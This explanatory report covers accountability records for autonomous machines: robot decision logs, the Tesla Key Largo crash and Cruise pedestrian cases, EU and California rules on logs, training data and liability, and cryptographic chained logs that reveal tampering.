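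In the simulation, TRACE took 0.12 milliseconds per decision, while a robot making ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each. The time grows with the number of objects and possible actions, and could be longer on a real robot's computer. The loss of flexibility is a bigger drawback. TRACE can use neural networks for individual stages, but the software has to expose the objects it detected, its beliefs and the actions it considered. An end-to-end model does not produce these, so its maker would have to divide it into stages or add readable outputs. The maker might then lose some of the single network's performance, and Temel did not measure how much. One advantage for makers is that outside reviewers could check the recorded decisions against safety rules without seeing the weights or training data.

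### Privacy and storage

The Flight Safety Foundation says that cockpit voice recorders caused conflicts over privacy, and later over how to protect the recordings. A care robot's recorder is more intrusive than one that records pilots at work, because it may film an elderly woman in her own home, along with visitors who never agreed to be filmed. An employer could also use muscle readings from an exoskeleton to monitor how hard someone works.

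The maker can reduce this risk by overwriting old records and encrypting images so that only an authorised investigator can open them. Recording distances and labels instead of images would protect people better, but then investigators could not replay the robot's perception. Blurring faces before storage creates a similar problem, because the robot used the unblurred image.

Images also take up a lot of space. At the size in the sample record, saving one image every ten seconds takes about 2.7 GB a day, and saving ten images a second takes about 265 GB. An ordinary drive can hold a day of one camera's images at the faster rate, but the maker still has to decide how long to keep them. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. A robot could save its recent records permanently when it detects an accident, but Rose's robot never detected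 her fall. In the case of the girl distressed over her robot dog, there would have been no single moment to trigger a save.

TRACE's records are much smaller than video. Temel estimates 1.7 to 4.2 GB per robot per day, or more than 30 petabytes for 100,000 robots over six months. Each robot's share is about 310 to 770 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. To save space, Temel suggests keeping full records for 24 hours, then keeping them only for decisions that a person or system has flagged and summarizing the rest. This would work for a collision that people report immediately. But if a parent complained three days later that a driverless car had passed a stopped school bus, and the decision had not been flagged, investigators would have only the summary.

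## The Tesla crash in Key Largo: evidence held by the maker

At 9:14 p.m. on 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into a couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car sent Tesla a detailed record of the crash within minutes. Angulo and the Benavides family later sued Tesla, but they did not get that record until more than five years after the crash, when their own experts recovered it from the car.

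### What the driver admitted and what the car detected

George McGee was driving with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within the lane and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. On roads like this one, it limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. He told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

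Anyone who knew only the outcome and McGee's confession would probably have blamed him alone. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists further facts that neither side disputed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes, although its collision warning and automatic braking could both work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. It showed a visual alert but recorded no reason for shutting off.

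The jury saw a video made from the recovered data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also claimed the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. The table shows what braking could have achieved at each distance, assuming the car braked immediately at 9 m/s², roughly the hardest braking police measured in Tempe. At that rate, the car would need about 140 feet to stop from 62 mph.

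| Event | Distance | Time left at 62 mph | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction comes into clear view | 1,000 feet | 11.0 s | Stops |
| Radar detects the Tahoe (plaintiffs' claim) | 350 feet | 3.8 s | Stops |
| Car detects a vehicle | 170 feet | 1.9 s | Barely stops |
| Car detects a pedestrian | 116 feet | 1.3 s | Hits at about 26 mph |

Both sides could use these figures. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video showed McGee had time to react. An attentive driver would have had plenty of time. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stressed that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending.

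It is less clear from the figures whether the software should have stopped the car. If it first detected the Tahoe at 170 feet, it had to start braking hard within about a third of a second to stop in time. At Autopilot's 45 mph limit, the car could have stopped within about 74 feet. McGee had overridden that limit by pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had also disabled the emergency brakes. Even the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, had not firmly concluded that the brakes should have activated.

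### Five years without the snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company over the mobile network. Tesla can turn the file into an "augmented" video, which shows what the system detected and planned on top of the camera footage.

Thadani and Siddiqui report that the car uploaded its snapshot that night and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an account of the trial transcripts that strongly favours the plaintiffs, puts the upload within about three minutes of the crash.

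About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One controlled the central screen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the deleted snapshot. Riso testified that a technician copied some data for him but told him it was corrupted. The technician swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. According to Electrek, Riso also testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated his written request for data. Tesla answered the request without supplying the snapshot.

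The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what happened after the families sued:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From May 2023 | Plaintiffs ask for the crash data and augmented video; Tesla finds front-camera footage and some logs but no snapshot |
| March and May 2024 | Court holds hearings on the missing data; Tesla says in May that it has no more log data |
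| August 2024 | Plaintiffs obtain the computers, which the highway patrol had kept |
| 30 October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers; the plaintiffs' experts then recover the whole snapshot |
| 14 April 2025 | Judge Beth Bloom orders Tesla to pay the costs of the delay |

The recovery could easily have failed. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but that could have started a software update, and a deleted file stays in a computer's memory only until something overwrites it. A hacker known as greentheonly, whom the plaintiffs had hired, objected strongly and worked from an exact copy of the memory instead. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he found the deleted data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

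Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said it normally indexed snapshots by the Autopilot computer's identification number and by trip. A search for both had found nothing, so it had concluded that the car never sent the file. Smith called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had known about the file from the start, tried to delete it and steered the police away from it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

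Bloom found a "negligent failure" by Tesla to locate and produce the evidence and made the company pay the related legal and expert fees. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld evidence or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs had asked her to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. She replied that such severe penalties require bad faith and real harm to the other side's case, and the plaintiffs had received everything three months before trial.

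Later coverage has made this finding less clear. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but it appears to confuse this case with another fatal crash case, described by Bolado (2025) in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*. In that case, a Florida state judge penalised Tesla for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle-testing documents and then supplying them in a nearly useless format.

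### The questions for the jury

Bloom let the claims that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers about its risks go to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. The plaintiffs had made all these claims before they recovered the snapshot. But once both sides knew that the car had detected a pedestrian and the end of the road, the jury could ask why it had carried on without a warning, and whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run there.

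The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have:

- **Restricted Autopilot to suitable roads.** The manual said that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Electrek reports Moore's testimony that the car's recovered map data marked this area as restricted for automatic steering.
- **Monitored drivers with a camera.** The car checked whether McGee's hands were on the wheel. In three months, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by shifting into park and then into drive.
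- **Made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.** The Tahoe was parked off the road beyond the junction.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It said no car available in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted or could have prevented a crash at his speed. McGee had testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot. But McGee also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, which supported the argument that the system had made him complacent.

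The snapshot did not settle every factual dispute. Bloom's summary of the undisputed facts lists an alert 66 seconds before the crash, warning that the cruise control would not brake, and no other alert until Autopilot shut off. Tesla's motion lists an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The periods differ slightly, but anyone reconciling the two counts would need the original records and an explanation of what Tesla's software treats as an alert.

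### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that the victims were bystanders. Under most states' rules, McGee would have recovered no damages if he had sued for his own injuries and a jury had divided the fault in the same way.

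It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the verdict. Tesla complained that Bloom had ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but still allowed the plaintiffs to argue that hiding data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects. In its motion, Tesla quotes Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, as believing that the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. Tollefson (2025), in *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case*, reports that a lawyer for the plaintiffs called the recovered data pivotal.

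All these people had an interest in the case. Two outside specialists, the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson, gave other explanations in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). They pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The jury could have reached its verdict on those grounds, and the division of fault does not show which evidence persuaded the jurors.

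Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Florida. In July, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that punishing Tesla for leaving out features that were not standard in 2019 would discourage companies from developing safety technology. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposed only the punitive damages.

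Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla. They asked the court to limit any punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), was last updated on 9 July and lists the appeal as pending.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

A company can also show officials a recording without making sure they learn what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

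Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video in the meetings, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The employees had not pointed out the dragging because they expected the video to make it obvious.

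A technical review by the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It had also failed to recognise that the woman was under the car. Officials could learn from a complete video that the taxi had dragged her, but they needed the software's internal records to find out why it had moved.

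The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. California's Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In a federal criminal case, Cruise also admitted submitting a false report and paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. These penalties were for what Cruise had told officials or failed to tell them. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

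### Who should hold the record

After the Model S marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion, only Tesla was meant to have one. That suits a company that wants to study crashes and improve its software, but a maker that may have to pay for a crash should not control the only usable record of it. Even an honest maker can lose the file through a careless search. The police lacked the snapshot in 2019, whether Tesla was hiding it or had failed to find it.

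Keeping a copy in the car would help, but the car may not stay intact for long. Nelson described cases in which an insurer sold the wreck and its parts ended up "strewn all over North America". Koopman advised people involved in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer, and to document who handles the memory card inside it. An injured pedestrian who doesn't own the car would find that hard to do. The owner has a personal interest in the record, since it could show that he was driving carelessly.

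It would be safer for the car to keep its copy of the crash data and send copies to both the maker and an independent custodian, such as an accident investigation agency. The file recovered in Key Largo had "airbag-deployment" in its name, according to Electrek, so the software had already classified the crash as serious. It could have used the same signal to protect the file from deletion. A custodian would also need to record every attempt to open or delete a file, and be able to copy files without switching on the damaged computer.

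A custodian who can't read a file gains little from holding it. Koopman says the data on Tesla's memory cards is in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and he could not recover the data from a similar crash today. Tighter security can protect drivers from thieves and make records harder to alter, but it also makes outsiders more dependent on the maker. A maker could give the custodian software to decode crash files without making that software public.

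The custodian should give different parties different levels of access. Accident investigators need the full record quickly, while police and injured people could apply to a court, which could remove footage of uninvolved passers-by. The maker also needs the data to fix faults in other cars. If a recorder meets the technical requirements of the ethical black box but only its maker can open it, investigators may still face the problem they had in Key Largo.

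Even when a court obtains the evidence, the public may never see it. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial. In this one, Angulo and the Benavides family turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted people to know what had happened to the data.

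## European Union rules on robot logs, training data and evidence

The victims of the Key Largo crash needed a court case and a hired hacker to get a record that Tesla already had. In the European Union, the law will soon require makers of many robots to keep certain records, and a company that fails to hand over evidence may have to prove its product was not defective.

Three laws matter here. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers what a machine must record. The AI Act, from 2024, contains rules on logs, explanations and training data. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, determines what an injured person can demand in court. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the AI Act and took most industrial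 robots out of its direct reach. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for putting the Product Liability Directive into national law; it covers products first supplied from this day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for sensitive uses such as hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
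| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027); matching rules for machinery must apply by then |

The EU corrected its product liability directive in May 2026, and it now covers products supplied after 8 December. Some guides, including Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, give the date as "after December 9".

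### What a machine must record

The Machinery Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including industrial arms. It excludes ordinary motor vehicles, so it wouldn't have applied to the cars in Tempe or Key Largo. Among its safety requirements are two separate duties to keep records:

| | Software log | Record of safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines | All | Those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy |
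| Contents | Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Data on how software-based safety systems made their decisions |
| Kept for | Five years after the upload | One year after collection |
| Who may ask for it | A national authority that gives reasons | A national authority that gives reasons |

Both records exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine meets the safety requirements. A machine must also be able to identify its safety software at any time, in an easily accessible form, and collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, authorised or not. An investigator needs this information to replay the right version of the software.

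The regulation doesn't specify how often a machine must record its decisions, in what format, or whether it must save what its sensors picked up. The maker of the warehouse arm could argue that a log line reading "no person detected" is enough, but nobody could replay the decision without the camera frame.

It is also unclear whether the arm needs a decision record at all. Its network learned from footage in the maker's workshop and has not changed since. Whether the duty applies depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. One passage requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggests a machine that keeps changing after it is sold. Other passages refer to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", which could include any trained network. On the narrower reading, the arm would not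 need a record, although its decisions are no easier to understand than those of a robot that keeps learning.

The word "self-evolving" also helps determine whether an outside body must assess the arm before it goes on sale, which in turn affects whether the AI Act classes its software as high-risk. A maker that successfully argued that its network was not self-evolving could therefore avoid several duties.

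### Code, weights and training data

Makers must keep a technical file for at least ten years after supplying a machine. An authority can demand the source code or programming logic of the safety software if it needs them to check compliance. But the regulation defines source code as the currently installed version, written in a programming language that people can understand. The seven billion weights of a model like OpenVLA don't fit that definition, and neither does a version the maker replaced after an accident.

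The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, partly fills this gap. It allows authorities to demand data about a product and access to its embedded software when necessary to check compliance.

The technical file of an autonomous machine needs only a description, "where appropriate", of the training data and of how the maker developed and tested the system. The warehouse arm's maker could truthfully write that it used footage of staff in working aisles, and a certifier who read this would have no particular reason to ask about vests.

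Where appropriate, makers must also design a self-evolving machine to tell operators "what it is going to do and why". This helps people working beside the robot anticipate its movements, but does not entitle an injured visitor to an explanation afterwards.

### What remains of the AI Act for robots

The AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or prioritising emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are products that need an outside assessment, or safety components of such products.

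Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. The provider (usually the maker) and the deployer (the organisation using it) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The act doesn't list the events robots must log, so the level of detail will depend largely on technical standards.

Article 86 of the act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask the deployer what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right would help a rejected job applicant but not the visitor in the warehouse, because it covers only the sensitive uses listed in the act, and braking a robot arm is not one of them. Even the applicant would get an account of the decision rather than the code, logs or training data.

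The Omnibus did not change the wording of these provisions, but it moved machinery to a part of the act where almost none of them apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Surgical robots and robot toys can still fall directly under the AI Act.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which is true of the duties the Commission has to carry over: technical requirements such as logging and data quality, the provider's duty to keep logs, monitoring after sale, and reports of serious incidents. But the list omits the deployer's duty to keep logs, so if the arm stores its logs on the warehouse company's server, a rule that binds only the maker may not protect them. It also omits a provision giving regulators full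 access to the training data of high-risk systems, so for machinery they would have to rely on their more general powers.

The main argument for these changes was cost. According to the Omnibus's preamble, technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance "heavier than expected", and applying both laws to the same machine might have led to overlaps. Yet the preamble also describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product-safety law without duplicating it, because they address problems such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Both points can be right. Robot makers benefit from one set of rules, but the new requirements will not protect people injured before August 2028, and how well they protect later victims will depend on how the Commission writes them.

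A grace period extends this delay for products still directly under the AI Act. If a maker lawfully supplies one unit before the high-risk rules start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether machinery will get a similar exemption.

### Public summaries of training data

Companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, must publish a summary of what they trained them on. This duty took effect in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 for models they released earlier. The Commission's official template, published in July 2025, asks for:

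- **Size.** The company picks a range for each type of data. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- **Datasets.** It names the large public datasets and describes the smaller ones in general terms. For private data, it states whether it has licences from rights holders and gives a general description of other private sources.
- **Websites.** It lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it collected from them. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
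- **Users and other models.** It states whether it trained on its users' data and names the general-purpose models that generated training data for it, where it knows them.
- **Processing.** It describes how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

Two models can both fall in the middle range for text even if one was trained on almost 10,000 times as much text as the other. The template doesn't require information about individual documents or pictures, labels, or how often the model was trained on each source.

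The summary could still give an examiner a starting point, for example by naming a model that generated some of the data. It would be much less useful for the warehouse arm. A network that only recognises when to stop is not a general-purpose model, so its maker would not have to publish a summary. If the maker had adapted a general-purpose model, that model's summary would cover its original training data but not the footage of staff in vests.

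### California's training-data law and xAI's challenge

California requires a wider range of companies than the EU does to publish such a summary. Its law AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, whether or not the model is general-purpose. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post the summary before offering a system to Californians (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law also covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies.

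The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also say how the data serve the system's purpose and whether they cleaned the data. Under the EU template, developers name domains and large datasets, while California's law is less specific about how much detail they must give.

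Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, partners' data and information from users, and gives a starting date of around 2018. The summary doesn't show whether a particular drawing was included or where the examples have gaps.

Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over its training data law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and xAI's datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it forces the company to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. It later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals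 what data to collect.

California replies that the law requires only a high-level description and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The state also argues that people can use the summaries to compare systems and look for likely sources of bias. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports disclosure. It argues in a brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large companies control what the public can find out about AI systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, adds that much of what xAI calls its secret is material it obtained from other people, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

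On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He said the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. At a hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest of the Ninth Circuit appeals court asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so Bernal's ruling was still the latest and the law remained in force.

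The trade-secret objection is weak against summaries as general as OpenAI's. It would be stronger against a demand for the full data, but neither California nor the EU requires companies to publish that. Forrest's question is harder to answer, because a law that doesn't specify the level of detail gives companies little idea of how much they must reveal.

### Evidence in a European court

An injured person needs more specific evidence than a public summary provides. She normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the maker holds most of the evidence. English and Irish courts have long had extensive disclosure procedures, but Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* notes that many EU countries have had very limited ones.

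Under the Product Liability Directive, a person suing a company must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a record is in a format that only the maker can read.

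Companies can ask the court to protect their trade secrets. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists possible measures, such as restricting access to documents, limiting who may attend a hearing and allowing only redacted material. These measures address much of the industry's objection, since a court can let the claimant's expert examine the training footage without showing it to competitors. But redaction needs care, because if the maker blurred whole bodies to protect its staff's privacy, it could also hide the vests.

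In some circumstances, the court must presume part of the claimant's case:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
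| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A product is not defective merely because the company later sold a safer version.

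The first presumption would have mattered in a case like the one over Key Largo. The judge there refused to infer from the missing data that Autopilot was defective, because such a penalty required bad faith. The directive's presumption doesn't require bad faith, so a careless search could be enough to trigger it. But a company that had already deleted a file could argue that the file was no longer at its disposal.

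The last presumption is particularly useful in cases involving end-to-end models, because a claimant's experts might be unable to explain one movement even with the weights, the logs and all the training data. She would then have to show only that a defect was likely. The directive's articles don't define "likely" or "excessive", so the courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### The warehouse arm in 2028

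Suppose the maker supplied the warehouse arm in June 2027 and updated its safety software in January 2028, and the arm hit the visitor on 1 March 2028. Both the Machinery Regulation and the new liability rules would apply.

| | Visitor | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Through a court, or from the warehouse if it cooperates | Yes | No |
| Record of safety decisions | Through a court, if it still exists | For a year, if the arm counts as self-evolving | No |
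| Camera frames | Through a court, if the arm saved them | If the arm saved them and they bear on compliance | No |
| Code and weights | Through a court, with protection for trade secrets | If necessary to check compliance | No |
| Training footage | Through a court, if necessary and proportionate | A description; more under general powers | No |
| Explanation of the arm's decision | No separate right | Can ask the maker for information | No |

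The visitor would have a good case. Witnesses could testify that she was in plain view. If her expert could arrange a test with a volunteer in ordinary clothes, it might show that the arm doesn't stop. This would help prove a defect without anyone explaining the network. The training footage would strengthen her case by showing that the maker had never filmed anyone without a vest. The maker would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, since the same simple test would have revealed it before the sale.

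The maker might blame the warehouse manager for ignoring an instruction that visitors must wear vests. The court would consider that instruction when deciding whether the arm was defective. It would also consider foreseeable use, and a visitor without a vest is easy to foresee. If the arm was defective, the manager's mistake would not reduce what the maker owed the injured visitor, although the visitor's own fault could.

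Her biggest problem may be that the record of the arm's decision could be gone before she sues. She has until at least 1 March 2031 to sue, because the three-year period starts only once she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The record has to last only one year, until 1 March 2029, while the log of the January update must last until January 2033. If she sued in 2030, she might be able to prove which software was running but not what it had decided. National law would determine whether she could make the maker preserve the record before she sued.

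The maker might also object that the two logs exist "exclusively" to show authorities that the machine complies. The Product Liability Directive contains no exception for such records, so a court could well order the maker to disclose them, but neither law explicitly settles the point. If the maker had kept no decision record, the visitor could argue that this broke a mandatory safety rule and that the court should presume a defect. The maker would reply that the record-keeping rule is not meant to prevent people from being hit.

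Whether the new rules apply also depends on the date of the sale. If the warehouse had bought the arm in 2025, neither the new record-keeping duties nor the new presumptions would apply, even though the accident happened in 2028. Industrial machines can stay in use for many years, so the new rules will leave out some victims for a long time.

None of these laws requires the maker to keep everything needed to retrain the network, which is what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted for systems that make decisions about people. The software log need only identify the versions uploaded, so it may not include a working copy of each. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against tampering, but the records still come from the maker's machine. A court can order the maker to hand over a file, but the visitor's expert needs some other way to check that it is the original.

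## Cryptographic proof of what an undisclosed system did

Cryptography can help the visitor's expert check that the maker has handed over the policy and log from the day of the accident. It can also let a maker prove what a robot computed without showing anyone the weights. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue for using such tools on automated decisions, and that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold anyone accountable.

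### What source code leaves out

Reading code is a poor way to find out what a program will do. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users. It came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years, and commercial tools designed to catch such mistakes missed it. With machine learning, the code reveals even less, because it shows how the program learns but not the rule it learned. The abstract for Kroll's talk, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, extends the argument to the underlying data.

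Even someone who understood the disclosed program perfectly could not tell whether the maker had used it. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, and a robot maker could likewise show inspectors one policy and install another. Randomness creates a similar problem. A lottery program draws different numbers each time, so rerunning it cannot show whether the announced winners came from the first draw or a later one.

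Disclosure is often unnecessary because people can get the assurance they need in other ways. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to be able to prove what they call procedural regularity, which has four parts:

- The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
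- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random inputs.

An organisation can prove all this while keeping the rule secret, but it has to design the system to produce such proofs. Kroll and colleagues think tools built in from the start can achieve much more than disclosure rules imposed on a finished system.

### Commitments and a chained log

Kroll and colleagues compare a cryptographic commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. The maker of the arm runs the policy file and a random key through a function that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint before the arm goes into use. After an accident, the maker gives the file and the key to the court's expert, who repeats the calculation. If the maker has changed a single weight, the fingerprints won't match.

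The random key keeps the contents secret. Without it, anyone could work out a short entry by guessing. If the arm's decision can only be "stop" or "carry on", a stranger could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one the maker had published.

A log needs more protection than a single cryptographic commitment, because it keeps growing. Kroll and colleagues point out that a log is an ordinary file, so someone can rewrite it to show events that never happened. The usual defence is to calculate each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint, so the entries form a chain.

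Real fingerprint functions are too long to work through by hand, but a toy one shows the principle. It adds each entry to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. In this example, each entry is the arm's speed in centimetres per second, and the chain starts from 512, the published fingerprint of the policy.

| Time | Speed | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
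| 14:07:30 | 80 | (512 + 80) × 37 = 21,904 | 904 |
| 14:07:31 | 80 | (904 + 80) × 37 = 36,408 | 408 |
| 14:07:32 | 65 | (408 + 65) × 37 = 17,501 | 501 |

The arm sends the last fingerprint, 501, to an outside custodian. Later, someone changes the middle speed from 80 to 20 so that the arm seems to have been slowing down. The middle fingerprint should now be 188, because (904 + 20) × 37 = 34,188, but the log still has 408. If the forger changes it to 188, the last fingerprint should be 361. Changing that too makes the log consistent again, but its last fingerprint no longer matches the custodian's 501.

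A forger could get the same fingerprint from the toy function by also changing the last speed to 285, since (188 + 285) × 37 is 17,501 again. The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, and its arithmetic is easy to reverse. A 32-byte fingerprint has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and cryptographers design the functions that produce it so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint.

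The chain protects only the log entries covered by fingerprints the arm has already sent. If the arm sends a fingerprint every minute, on the minute, anyone who controls it has 28 seconds after the accident at 14:07:32 to rewrite the log. Sending one every second would shorten that time and use less than 3 MB of data a day.

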